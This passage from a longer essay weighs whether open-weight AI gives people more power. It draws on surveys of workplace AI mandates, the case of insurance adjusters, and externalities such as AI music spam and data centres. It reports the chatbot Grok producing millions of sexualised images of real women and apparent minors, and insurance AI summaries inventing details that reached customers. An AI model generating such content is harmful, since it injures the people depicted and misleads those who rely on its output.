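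### Feelings about open and closed models

None of the studies and polls above compares how people feel about open and closed models. The British experiment used ChatGPT. Most participants in the Google study also used ChatGPT, and the other main services they used, such as Gemini and Copilot, ran on a provider's computers too. One American salesman switched to DeepSeek, whose developer publishes its weights, after ChatGPT got stuck on a problem, and he told the researchers that DeepSeek solved it at once. Pollsters usually ask about "AI" in general, so one respondent may be thinking of a chatbot and another of a facial recognition camera.

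None of this evidence directly supports the special claim for openness, though it may still be true, at least for some people. A programmer who has lost work because a company withdrew a model might feel much more secure with her own copy, while someone who uses a chatbot for recipes might not notice any difference.

Researchers could test whether having their own copy of a model makes people feel more in control by giving all participants the same model for free, with the same interface and speed. Half would use it through an account with a company, and half would have their own copy on a computer the researchers had set up. The two groups might feel much the same for months. The comparison would be most useful after the company changed or shut down its version, when only the people with their own copies could carry on as before.

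## When the employer chooses the AI

Ahmad Jackson handled claims at an American insurance company that began using AI in 2025 to take customers' first reports of damage. According to the WIRED article *You Know Who Really Hates AI* (Taylor, 2026), the system flooded him and his colleagues with claims that belonged to other departments. The AI summaries he read also contained invented details. When he unknowingly repeated these to customers or their lawyers, they were furious with him. He soon left for another insurer.

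A cheaper system would not have helped Jackson, because when an employer buys AI, the savings from a lower price go first to the employer. The employer also decides which staff must use the AI and for which tasks, and can monitor them as they use it. It benefits from the time staff save, unless they can bargain for higher pay or shorter hours. Open weights don't change this, because staff still have to use whatever model their employer installs.

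A lower price can even make things worse, because employers can then require everyone to use AI at less cost. *Companies rethinking approach of pushing staff to just use AI more* (The Irish Times, July 2026) linked the change of approach to rising costs. If costs fall again, some companies may go back to pushing staff to use AI more.

### What employees write about AI

Employees use the website Glassdoor to review their employers anonymously, listing "pros" and "cons". Allwork.Space's *Workers Are Turning Against AI At Work, Especially Women* (2026) summarises Glassdoor's analysis of American reviews that mention AI. The share of mentions that appeared only as a pro fell from 81% in 2019 to 43% in 2026, when 53% appeared only as a con. Company leaders were the most positive group, with 67% of their comments favourable. Insurance claims adjusters, who investigate claims and work out what the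 insurer should pay, were the most negative, with 98% of their comments unfavourable.

*Why office workers are turning against AI* (Merchant, 2026) quotes Glassdoor's breakdown of the complaints, given as percentages of the negative comments that went into detail.

| Complaint | Share |
|---|---|
| AI is replacing workers, or will | 20% |
| The employer forces staff to use AI tools | 14% |
| The company neglects its main business for AI | 13% |
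| The employer uses AI for surveillance or to communicate with staff | 10% |
| The company is moving too slowly on AI | 9% |
| Managers expect too much from AI | 8% |
| AI is likely to disrupt the company's line of business | 7% |

About a quarter of the detailed complaints are about forced use or surveillance, which come closest to the feeling that AI is being imposed on people. Nearly one complaint in ten came from people who wanted their employer to move faster on AI, so a negative comment doesn't always mean the writer dislikes AI.

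These percentages cover only workers who chose to post a review and mentioned AI in it. Keum and Wang (2026), in *Positional Technology*, found references to AI in 0.91% of Glassdoor comments in 2026. The 98% therefore describes adjusters who felt strongly enough to bring AI up, and an adjuster who finds it mildly useful probably wouldn't mention it. The people who mentioned AI in 2019, before ChatGPT, may also have included more employees of companies that were building it than those who mentioned it later.

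The results also depend on how researchers classify the comments. The AIDE Institute, which tracks companies' use of AI, studied 4,278 Glassdoor reviews that discussed AI at large American companies. Axios' *When AI messaging outruns the implementation* reports that even in the most critical group of companies, the institute classed only 27.5% of the reviews as negative. It also reports that reviewers who criticised AI rated senior management 1.9 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.0 among those who praised it. Some of the critics may already have been angry with their managers and added AI to their complaints.

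### What workers say when pollsters ask

In June 2026 the polling company Ipsos questioned 1,533 American workers for Groundwork Collaborative, a left-leaning think tank. The think tank's *AI at Work* (2026) reports that 51% thought widespread AI at work would benefit only or mostly owners and executives, while 6% thought most or all of the benefits would go to workers.

About three in ten workers used AI on the job at least weekly. Half of those without a degree who earned less than $50,000 never used it at work, whereas 80% of graduates did at least occasionally. Graduates were also more likely to expect AI to improve their own job (46%, compared with 19% of people with a high-school education). But two-thirds of all workers expected AI to make work worse in general, and this hardly varied with education or income. Many graduates evidently expect to benefit from a change they think will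 be bad for workers as a whole.

SHRM, an American association for human-resources managers, surveyed 5,875 workers in March and April 2026. It found that 45% of people early in their careers felt pressure to use AI. Some 38% of workers said such pressure came from their company's leaders, 36% from their own manager and 37% from themselves. ETS, a testing organisation, found that 65% of workers used AI mainly because they needed to stay competitive. Like the job applicants who can't safely refuse a tool their rivals have, these workers may feel they have no choice even if no manager has told them to use AI.

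SHRM's results also differ by rank.

| | Staff who manage nobody | Managers | Directors and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard from senior leaders before the company adopted AI | 33% | 55% | 74% |
| Trust what senior leaders say about AI | 47% | 65% | 80% |
| Say AI has raised what their employer expects of them | 35% | 55% | 70% |
| Hours a week they think AI saves them | 4 | 7 | 9 |

Directors felt the biggest rise in expectations, so extra pressure can't by itself explain why junior staff are less enthusiastic. Junior staff did save less time, four hours a week, and they spent about three hours a week correcting AI output. If the four hours don't already allow for those corrections, their net saving is about one hour. SHRM recruited its sample from an online panel and did not weight it to match the workforce, so the differences between ranks are more useful than the overall levels.

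Gallup has surveyed a panel of American workers since 2023. Makridis reports in *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do* that frequent users of AI were more than twice as likely as occasional users to think they would very probably lose their job to technology within five years. Only 3 to 4% of all workers were that worried. Frequent users often have jobs in which AI can do many of the tasks, so using it may not be what frightens them. Still, the finding goes against the idea that people stop fearing AI once they are used to it.

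Treatment by the employer seemed to matter more. The extra fear among frequent users was 6.8 percentage points smaller for workers who felt most respected, and 11.1 points smaller for those who felt their organisation cared about their wellbeing. Makridis found the same pattern when he followed individual workers over time, so a cheerful temperament alone doesn't explain why some people feel both respected and safe. But a company about to cut jobs may also start treating people worse, which would produce the same result. Gallup, which sells advice on management, has an interest in the finding. A manager can also treat staff well without giving them any say in which AI they use.

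### Whether power explains the difference

Brian Merchant thinks people's feelings about AI at work depend mostly on how much power they have there. He argues that workers can feel good about it only if they can decide when to use it and are reasonably safe from replacement, surveillance and worse working conditions. He adds that bosses rarely get into trouble for an error in an AI-written memo, whereas an accountant has to answer for every figure.

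Keum and Wang provide the best test of this idea. They examined 12 million Glassdoor reviews and estimated each reviewer's rank from their job title. Senior employees mentioned AI more often than junior ones, even within the same firm, year and occupation. The link with rank was more than twice as strong for mentions in the "pros" section of a review as in the "cons" section. Senior employees tended to connect AI with strategy and productivity, while junior employees tended to connect it with careers, skills and relations with colleagues. Senior employees were also more likely to list outsourcing as a pro, which suggests that the divide is partly about who makes the decisions.

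The evidence on tone is weaker than the evidence on how often people mention AI. Because few reviews discuss AI, Keum and Wang could compare the tone of reviews by people in the same firm and year, but not in the same occupation. Senior employees are also paid more and often have more interesting work, either of which could make them more positive about AI. The job titles also don't show who chose the tools. Software engineers were fairly positive in Glassdoor's analysis, although many of them manage nobody.

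Much of the hostility could be about layoffs rather than power. Reviews that criticised AI were six times as likely as others to mention layoffs. The adjusters had good reason to worry, because employment in their occupation fell by 21% in the year to May 2026, according to Taylor. Claims Journal reports that advertisements for entry-level adjusters had fallen by nearly 50% since early 2024, compared with 15% for entry-level jobs generally.

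Across the economy, the link between AI and unemployment is much less clear. SIEPR, an economic research institute at Stanford, found that since 2022 unemployment had risen by 0.77 percentage points in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. Workers may still blame AI because employers do. In SHRM's survey, 45% of workers whose organisation had restructured said it had directly attributed the change to AI. SHRM suspects that companies sometimes use AI as an excuse for cuts they were making anyway. But fear of layoffs can't be the whole explanation, since three-quarters of the reviews that listed AI as a con did not mention them.

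Bad tools are another possible cause. The AIDE Institute compared how much companies' leaders talked about AI with how much they had put into practice. Where leaders had said more than they had done, 27.5% of reviews that discussed AI were negative. The share was 12.6% where they had said and done a lot, and 7.2% where they had done more than they said. All these companies have bosses and junior staff, so differences in rank can't easily account for the gap. But companies that introduce AI well may also consult their staff more.

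Adjusters have to work with bad tools and also take responsibility for the errors. One reviewer quoted in Claims Journal complained of spending 15 to 20 minutes at a time correcting AI's mistakes because supervisors didn't check anything. Sandy Avina, a former adjuster, told Taylor that a smudge on a lawyer's document can lead to a wrong payment. Customers often don't know that AI was involved and assume the adjuster made the mistake. Better software would reduce this problem, as would letting adjusters refuse a summary they don't trust or making whoever bought the software answer for its errors.

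Merchant would count all of this as a lack of power, since powerful people can protect themselves from layoffs, bad software and blame. That makes his theory hard to disprove. A narrower version, that people mind AI less when they can choose whether to use it, is easier to test.

### Employees with a quota

*When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies a medical device company that required about 5,000 employees to send its AI assistant at least 200 queries a month. Many employees used the assistant for the first time after the order. But unusually many stopped at almost exactly 200, and 31% of all queries were repeats or had nothing to do with work.

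The company later cut the target to 100 and changed its incentives. It did this in some branches before others, so the researchers could compare branches. Queries fell by 30%, and about nine-tenths of the lost queries were repeats or off-task. The number of useful queries hardly changed. Monthly sales per salesperson rose by 7%, perhaps because staff had more time for customers.

The company kept a quota throughout, so the results show the effect of a gentler mandate, not of free choice. Query and sales figures don't measure whether people resented the target less. However, they show that an employer can mistake compliance for enthusiasm, and that usage data from workplaces with quotas may overstate how much people benefit from AI.

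Some Chinese employers go further, according to Huxiu's *AI使用纳入绩效考核* (2026). An internet company in Shenzhen expects AI to write more than 80% of its programmers' code and marks down those who fall short. Programmers there post screenshots in a group chat to protest that the monitoring software has counted AI's code as their own. Another company requires designers to make over 40% of their images with AI. The designers now have to produce twice as much as before, and may need dozens of attempts to get one usable image.

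Arvind Karunakaran, who studies management at Stanford, thinks orders to use AI may raise productivity at first but later leave employees feeling devalued, so they do the minimum. He recommends encouraging people to experiment and share what works. Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026), which quotes his comments from the Washington Post, also cites a survey by Gallup and the non-profit Jobs for the Future in which more than half of employees said they had less say than they wanted over new technology at work. This fits the experiments in which people accepted a forecasting model more readily once they could adjust its predictions. But the survey doesn't show that employees would be happier if they had more say. A company could test this by letting randomly chosen branches decide how to use an AI assistant, while the others use the same assistant under a quota.

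### Knowledge that used to stay with the worker

An employer may also want staff to use its AI because the system can record how they work. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that this could move decisions up to head office. They start from the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that central planning fails because much useful knowledge belongs to people on the spot, who can't easily pass it on. A café manager, for example, knows what the neighbours like to eat. In their view, AI weakens this argument because it turns such knowledge into data that a company can copy and lets head office process far more of it.

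Their model asks whether a company with two cafés produces more if head office owns them or if each manager owns one. Suppose a manager puts extra effort into learning local tastes. Let λ be the number of times more that effort yields when head office runs the cafés together, and let α be the share of its value that the manager could get without head office. Central ownership is certain to produce more if

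λ > 1 + 3α

If α is 0.2, coordination has to multiply the yield by more than 1.6. The threshold rises with α because a manager who owns the café can keep it if she falls out with head office, whereas under central ownership she would leave with nothing. Owning the café therefore gives her a stronger reason to learn the trade.

This condition applies only if head office can obtain the manager's knowledge. If the knowledge stays in her head, owning the ovens is no use to head office without her, and in the model it is always better for her to own them. Once AI has recorded what she knows, head office can have both the ovens and the knowledge.

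Head office also has limited attention. If there are N cafés and it can keep track of K of them, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α × (N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 cafés and α at 0.2, coordination has to multiply the yield by about 2.4 if head office can follow 50 of them, but by only 1.2 if AI lets it follow all 100.

The model compares total output and doesn't account for how the managers feel about losing control. Most employees never owned the business, but knowing things their employer didn't made them harder to replace. Some seem to understand this. According to Taylor, some adjusters worry that they are training their replacements, and Huxiu mentions employees who leave AI's mistakes uncorrected so that it won't learn their job.

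Some companies centralised decisions in this way long before modern AI. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used a computer system to decide when each shop should mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Its co-founder Debbi Fields said a manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Ursula Franklin would have called this prescriptive technology. Walmart linked its stores by satellite from 1987, and staff at headquarters decided what each one would stock. These cases show that a company can take decisions away from local managers once it has their information, but they don't show how far AI will extend the practice.

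Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that some decisions will stay local. AI handles rare situations badly, the law may require a human decision, and customers may insist on one. Geoffrey Conrad, an insurance executive in Alabama, told Taylor that when his house burned down he needed somebody to make sure his family was all right. He said he would have been furious if AI had produced an estimate from photographs.

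### Workers who bring their own AI or leave

The economist Avi Goldfarb thinks AI could have the opposite effect. He points out in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that much of a franchise's valuable knowledge is at headquarters, where staff understand marketing and supply chains, while the local manager follows a manual. A café owner with a good AI model could forecast demand and plan stock without the franchise, and might decide to leave it. Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals with AI did as well as teams without it.

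His argument depends on AI being widely available, and he thinks competition between several models, including open ones, would help. Cheap or open AI could give some workers a real choice, if they can work for themselves. A designer may need little more than a computer and some clients. An adjuster could perhaps advise customers on their claims, but couldn't start an insurance company without a licence and a lot of capital. Moving to another employer, as Jackson did, gets harder as adjusters' jobs disappear, and the next insurer may use similar software.

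Others stay in their jobs and use AI that their employer hasn't provided. In SHRM's survey, 8% of workers used AI for work although their organisation had not adopted it, and 30% admitted to knowingly breaking their employer's rules on AI. The rule-breakers mostly used unapproved accounts with ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot. Employers most often approve these same tools, so many rule-breakers seem to have wanted convenience or freedom from the company's restrictions more than a different model. Of the rule-breakers, 61% faced consequences. Some had also uploaded confidential data, which could harm customers who had no part in the decision.

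Workers who choose their own AI tools aren't guaranteed a share of the gain either. Huxiu quotes a programmer at a small Chinese company that doesn't pay for AI. Heavy users like the programmer spend up to 1,000 yuan (about $140) a month of their own money on models such as DeepSeek and Kimi, which both have open weights. The programmer's employer got more work done and the AI company got paid, but the programmer's workload stayed the same.

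## Harm to people who are not the users

Ahmad Jackson's insurance company chose its AI system, but its customers heard invented details about their claims. Economists call such an effect an externality, a harm or benefit that falls on people who took no part in the decision. Cheaper AI can increase this harm even if everyone who uses it is satisfied.

Let b be what a particular use of AI is worth to the user, p its price, and h the harm it does to other people. The user goes ahead if

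b > p

If the price just covers the cost of the computing, people as a whole gain only if

b > p + h

When the price of AI falls, people start using it for things that weren't worth the old price. These new uses are worth less to the users than the earlier ones, but each may do as much harm to other people.

Suppose a marketer earns an average of 1 cent from each automated phone call, before costs, and the person who answers would have paid 10 cents to be left alone. If each call costs 5 cents, the marketer makes none. If AI cuts the cost to half a cent, the marketer calls all 10,000 people in a town, makes a profit of $50 and causes $1,000 worth of annoyance. A survey of the tool's users would include the marketer, who is happy with it, but not the people who were called.

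An externality can also be a benefit. People in Kerala paid less for fish because the fishermen had phones. The residents of the town might also get their own AI to screen their calls. Cheap AI can therefore protect the people affected if their own AI can block or undo the harm, which is possible in some cases but not in others.

Devlin (2026) writes in *Down with AI doom* that technology is "used by us, but it's also used on us". Devlin leads an institute at King's College London that surveyed people in the UK about resistance to AI. Of the respondents, 70% thought AI would be difficult or impossible to avoid, and one saw a vast difference between "stopping using AI and stopping being exposed to AI". Devlin's article doesn't explain how the institute chose the respondents, so the 70% may not apply to the whole country.

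### Sexual deepfakes

The harm is most obvious when someone uses AI to make a realistic sexual image of a real person without their consent. The image may be free to make, and the person shown may not know about it until a classmate or colleague has seen it.

Open-weight image models contribute to this harm because anyone can alter them and share the result. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) looked for altered versions that produce images of one identifiable person. On Civitai, a website where people share image models, they found 34,439 versions labelled "Celebrity", which users had downloaded almost 15 million times by December 2024. They examined 2,083 versions from Civitai and a second site more closely, and 96% depicted women. Not all of the women were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

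These figures don't measure how many sexual images people made. About 14.5% of the "Celebrity" versions carried the label "sexy" and far fewer had an explicit label, though the site's rules gave uploaders a reason to hide what a version was for. Someone who downloads a version can also use it to make any number of images, or none.

Only 2,804 accounts had uploaded these versions, and one account was responsible for 975 of them. Hawkins and colleagues think banning the most active uploaders could help. They found no versions designed to produce realistic images of children, which Civitai forbids and actively blocks. The operators of a website that hosts open models can therefore enforce a rule when they want to, but they can't delete copies that people have already downloaded.

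Surveys suggest that many teenagers have come across sexual deepfakes. Hawkins and colleagues cite one in which 15% of American high-school students had heard of a deepfake of somebody connected with their school, and another in which 13% of British teenagers had experienced one. These figures don't show how many teenagers have appeared in such an image, because hearing about a case is much more common than being its victim, and "experienced" could include having seen a picture of someone else.

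*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) cites a 2021 interview study with 75 participants on sexual images made or shared without consent. The victims described isolation, a break with their earlier social lives and a threat to their whole existence. The study predates today's image generators, so it mostly covers the effects of other kinds of image, but a viewer who can't tell that a picture is fake may treat its victim as if it were real.

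Victims also have trouble getting the images removed. Fontana and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers reported non-consensual sexual images to the social network X, which removed none of them within three weeks. When the researchers filed copyright complaints instead, X acted quickly.

### The same abuse on a central service

The largest known burst of such images came from a service controlled by one company, not from open-weight models. Grok is a chatbot made by xAI that anyone on X can address in public. In December 2025 xAI let it edit pictures. The New York Times (2026) found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and estimated that at least 1.8 million of them were sexualised images of women.

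The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok generated about 3 million sexualized images over 11 days, including roughly 23,000 that appeared to show children. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the group didn't separate altered photographs of real people from pictures of people who don't exist. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) therefore goes further than the evidence when it describes all 3 million as non-consensual.

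On 9 January 2026, xAI limited the editing of existing images to paying users. Five days later, X restricted Grok's ability to undress real people.

Some of the abuse continued. Fontana and colleagues collected public conversations with Grok from 19 February to 27 March. They used an AI model, with human checks, to examine about 50,000 conversations in which Grok had produced an image. About 3% contained a sexualised image of a real person, requested without that person's consent. Of the people targeted, 80.9% appeared to be women, and 22.7% were private individuals. The New York Times had counted sexualised images of women more broadly, so the two results can't be used to measure how much the restrictions helped. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that such images were still available.

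Central control gave xAI the power to prevent this but didn't make xAI use it. EU law requires X to assess the risks its service creates. Vergnolle (2026) points out in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok, and that X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025. In early December 2026 the European Commission's investigation was still open.

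Grok also posted its pictures where the victim's followers could see them, whereas someone who makes an image with a model on a home computer still has to find somewhere to publish it.

### What the European ban can reach

The outrage over Grok led the EU to ban "nudifier" systems, according to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026). The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. According to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), a company may not offer an AI system whose purpose is to make realistic intimate or sexually explicit images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. A company also breaks the law if its system lacks adequate safeguards and such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". Users break the law only if they use a system to make such images. Separate wording bans systems that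 produce child sexual abuse material.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the maximum is the lower of the two, so a firm with a turnover of €1 million could be fined at most €70,000.

The ban in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has two gaps. It leaves out realistic pictures that don't show intimate parts or sexual activity, so some of the Grok images that Fontana and colleagues counted, in which a woman appeared in a revealing costume, would remain legal under it, though other laws may cover them. And after misuse, a developer must take only the corrective measures that are reasonable for the way it released the system, which requires less of one that has published its model's weights, because it can't track what happens to each copy.

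The Commission is therefore also looking at how people find these tools. It announced in *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* that it had asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep the apps off their services. It considers app stores the main route to the apps. If that is right, pressure on a few large companies could stop many casual users, but not someone who already has a model on their own computer. Early evidence on legal bans is discouraging. Fontana and colleagues cite research that found a new American law hadn't suppressed activity on three forums where people made such images.

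More decentralised access would probably make sexual deepfakes a worse problem. A careful provider can block a type of request for all users at once and close a loophole on the day it learns of it, but nobody can do that for thousands of private copies. The difference would be small if the provider were as careless as xAI was in January. Zuckerberg's balance of power, in which everyone's AI keeps everyone else's in check, would not help a woman shown in such a picture, because she gains nothing from having an image generator too.

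### Music that hardly anyone plays

People who make a living from music face a milder harm, because tracks made with cheap AI fill the places where they look for listeners. The French streaming service Deezer received about 30,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in September 2025 and about 75,000 in April 2026, or 44% of all uploads, according to Music In Africa's *AI-generated music surges on Deezer as synthetic uploads spike sharply*. By October the daily number was nearly 90,000, according to Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content*.

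The AI tracks seem to have added to other music uploads rather than replaced them. In January 2026 Deezer received 60,000 AI tracks a day, 39% of all uploads, which implies about 94,000 other tracks a day. The April figures imply about 95,000.

Few people listen to the AI tracks, which account for only 1 to 3% of all plays on Deezer. Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud* reports that up to 85% of plays of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, compared with 8% across the whole catalogue. If 15% of the plays of AI tracks are genuine, they make up less than 0.5% of all plays on Deezer. A Deezer researcher told Michigan Public (2025) that the company found much of the music was essentially spam, after wondering whether it came from a new musical scene or reflected a younger generation's taste.

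Fraudsters use fake plays to collect royalties. As the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) explains, a streaming service pays musicians from a limited pool of money, so every fraudulent payment leaves less for everyone else. Suppose a service shares out $100,000 for 10 million plays, and a band with 100,000 plays gets $1,000. If a fraudster adds 200,000 fake plays, the band gets about $980 and has no way of noticing the loss.

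Deezer doesn't pay for the fraudulent plays it detects, so the loss depends on how many it misses. AI tracks also account for a minority of the fake plays on Deezer, roughly a tenth to a third if they get 1 to 3% of all plays and 85% of those are fake. The law firm Venable (2026) argues that the main risk comes from how abundance changes incentives. Someone who can produce thousands of tracks for almost nothing can spread fake plays across them, which is harder to spot than a million plays of one song.

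Decentralised access would change little here. The tracks are cheap whether they come from a company's service or a model at home, and the fraudster still has to get them past Deezer. Open models could make the tracks somewhat harder to label. Since December 2026 the EU has required companies whose systems were already on sale to mark their AI's output in a machine-readable form, as Jarovsky notes, but someone who controls a copy of a model may be able to switch the marking off. Deezer has its own detection tool, so it doesn't depend on these marks, and it keeps the tracks it identifies out of its recommendations.

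Musicians benefit when streaming services can tell real listeners from fake ones. Using cheap AI to make more music themselves would only add to the oversupply.

### Decisions about applicants and claimants

A person's own AI is more useful when an organisation uses AI to make a decision about them. Suppose a housing office refuses a woman's benefit claim because its software has recorded her monthly income as €2,400 instead of €1,200. The letter states the figure and gives her a month to appeal. A chatbot can compare the letter with her payslips, find the rule that applies and draft the appeal. A free chatbot could do all this, so cheap access matters most. If she ran a model on her own computer, she also wouldn't have to send her financial records to a technology company.

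A man who applies for a warehouse job may be in a much weaker position. Software ranks him 140th out of 400 applicants, and he gets a rejection email that gives no reason. His chatbot can help him ask for one, but it can't detect that the software misread the dates on his CV. Even if he finds out, the company will probably have filled the job by then.

How many people win an appeal can depend heavily on what the organisation tells them. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that an office wrongly refuses 100 people and only ten of them learn that there is a mistake they can challenge. If three in ten appeals succeed when people write them alone and six in ten succeed when they have AI, free access to AI raises the number who win from three to six. If the office told all 100 people the reason for the refusal and how to appeal, 30 would win without AI and 60 would win with it.

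An individual's AI also can't easily detect discrimination, because that usually shows up only when someone compares many cases. The European Union's regulation gives the example of software that scores applications for public permits and is biased against certain groups. Under strict conditions, it lets companies and public bodies use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to look for this kind of bias, but a rejected applicant has only their own case to examine. An AI is equally unhelpful for contesting a harsh rule that the software applied correctly.

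The EU treats AI in employment and essential services as high-risk, but stronger legal duties for organisations that use AI in this way are on hold. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* proposed delaying the duties until 2 December 2027, and the final law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them. European data-protection law already lets people ask for a human to review some fully automated decisions, but they need to know that a computer made the decision.

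In *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*, Daly (2026) proposes that before public agencies sign a contract for an AI system, they publish what data it needs and who can suspend it if something goes wrong. Daly, whose project develops decentralised infrastructure, also hopes that open-source development will let more people examine how such tools work, which could help outside researchers find faults. But the weights of a general model wouldn't reveal the instructions the housing office had given it, or the wrong income in the office's records.

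Wider access should therefore help people who are given a reason and have a right to appeal, and make little difference to the rest. It could also have bad side effects. Cheap AI may lead more employers and agencies to automate their decisions, including small employers and agencies that had no reason to before. And if everybody sends a well-written appeal, the office may take longer to reach each one, which would hurt people who wrote theirs without AI.

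### Living near a data centre

The harm from data centres comes from producing the AI, whatever people use it for. People who live near a data centre have to deal with the building, its power lines and its demand for water, even when the user is someone in another country asking a chatbot for a recipe.

Devlin describes protesters in the UK marching against data centres that they say would drain public supplies of drinking water. Electricity is another concern. Daly cites International Energy Agency figures showing that data centres' electricity demand rose by 17% worldwide in 2025, while total demand rose by 3%. The promise of jobs didn't stop the booing at the Indiana planning meeting that Jasmine Sun described, which suggests that some objections are not about money. Daly thinks residents need a say in whether a site goes ahead, and some of the anger may come from not having had one.

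Some people hope that running smaller models at home would reduce the burden. In *keep your models close*, the blogger vbuckenham argues that a local model gives users control over its energy use and puts that use on their own electricity bills. This is a good point about externalities, because the person who benefits from each answer also pays for the power and puts up with the fan noise. vbuckenham also feels "very differently" about local models for other reasons, comparing them to a gift and remote models to rent. But the blogger gives no measurements of energy use and accepts that training may have been expensive.

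Most of the saving would come from using a small model, and a data centre can run a small model too. The data centre would probably use less electricity per answer than a home computer, because its chips are more efficient and handle many people's questions at once. The best open-weight models are far too big to run on a home computer, so most people who use them would still depend on a data centre.

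Training would stay in large sites even if people ran models at home. Suppose a developer uses 50 gigawatt-hours of electricity to train a model and 100 to answer questions over the model's life. If half of the questions moved to home computers, the data centres would use 100 gigawatt-hours instead of 150. But if the next model took three times as much electricity to train, their total would rise to 200, even with half of the questions still answered at home. Developers of open-weight models also need sites for training, and more sites would be needed if more organisations trained their own models.

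Decentralised access might therefore ease the burden slightly, mainly by slowing the growth in demand for answers from data centres, so some towns might never receive a proposal for one. But a town with a data centre for training would bear the same burden however many of its residents ran a small model at home.

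## Access compared with a say in decisions

Someone who runs an open-weight model at home has no more influence over a proposed data centre than a neighbour who has never used AI. Critics of open AI think the same is true of most decisions about the technology. They argue that publishing a model's weights lets more people use it but leaves power with the companies that already had it.

### What a downloaded model still depends on

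David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West make this objection in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024). They accept that outsiders can examine, reuse and build on an open model. But anyone who wants to compete with the large companies also needs data, people to label and check it, programming tools and enormous computing power, and a few firms control most of these. Even free tools can help the firms that make them. Many developers build AI with PyTorch, which came from Meta, or TensorFlow, from Google. When outsiders use the same tools as Meta, Meta can cheaply adopt their improvements and hire people who already know its methods.

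West helps to run the AI Now Institute, a research group that is highly critical of the industry. Its *Artificial Power* describes AI as fundamentally a matter of power concentrated in large technology companies, and its *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* argues that a few firms are well placed to capture the market.

Scott (2026), in *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, applies the objection to two letters from July 2026. Nvidia and Microsoft led the first, which favoured open weights. Four days later, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to help develop ways of slowing AI development. Scott thinks both letters lead to the same two-tier arrangement, although their aims seem opposed. Institutions everywhere would build downloadable models into work and public services, while a few companies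 kept the most powerful systems and helped write the rules for them.

Scott points out that Nvidia leads the market for advanced AI chips, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google lead the market for renting out computers. All four signed the open-weights letter. He also notes that most open-weight models fall short of the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, which requires the full training code and detailed information about the data. The same weights are more useful to some owners than to others. A person at home might run a small model, while a government agency can connect a large one to its records and use it to monitor and classify people.

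This opinion piece treats some quite different kinds of dependence as alike. Nvidia can charge a high price for a chip, but it doesn't see what the buyer asks a model or decide which questions the model will answer. The provider of a closed model can do both. A company that rents out computers can cut a customer off, but a customer with an open-weight model can move it to another company's computers.

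Scott's stronger point is that workers and the public have no vote on what data a developer uses or where an agency installs the model, and they wouldn't gain one if the developer also published its training code.

The history of the internet suggests that openness in AI may not last. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) describes how open technical standards let the digital economy grow, and how the largest companies then built closed services on top of them. Anyone can still set up a website, but many small businesses depend on a search engine or an app store to reach their customers.

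### What the option to leave can do

Supporters of open models reply that people don't need a vote if they can credibly threaten to leave. Suppose a hospital pays a company to summarise patients' records with a closed model, and the company announces that it will start keeping the records for two years. If the hospital has already tested an open-weight model and could switch within a month, it can refuse the new terms. As Hirschman argued, complaints carry more weight when a customer could leave, so the company may back down without the hospital switching.

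The threat to switch works only if the replacement is good enough and the hospital can afford the move. *Owners, not renters*, by Firefox maker Mozilla, argues that open models are quickly catching up with closed ones in ability but remain harder to use and to connect to other software. Mozilla expects openness to win only where it is the better deal. For most programmers, using a closed service is still the fastest way to build something.

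People can also change an open model themselves instead of asking the developer to do it. SEA-LION, a project by governments and companies, builds language models for Southeast Asia, and its recent versions start from open-weight models by Google, Meta and Alibaba. Its engineers don't have to persuade an American company that Burmese or Tamil is worth the expense. But they still depend on somebody releasing the next open model. As recently as 2017, Chatham House notes, the philosopher Nick Bostrom could observe that leading AI developers operated "with a high degree of openness".

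The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. The AI Now Institute's *The Openness Imperative* (2024) argues that "meaningful" openness challenges concentrated power, because a few companies now control access through their licences and prices. It supports openness as one part of "public AI", in which the public also helps develop the technology. On the other side, Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026) concedes that even a well-funded open research effort won't match the budgets of the largest private laboratories. Konwinski hopes having less money will push researchers towards ideas the laboratories have overlooked.

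The supporters are right about organisations and skilled individuals who choose their own AI and can run an alternative, but the critics are right about nearly everyone else. If the hospital wants to use AI to send patients home sooner, being able to change models gives it more bargaining power with the AI company but doesn't help the patients. They would have to change hospitals or persuade this one to listen.

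### Whether people keep their bargaining power

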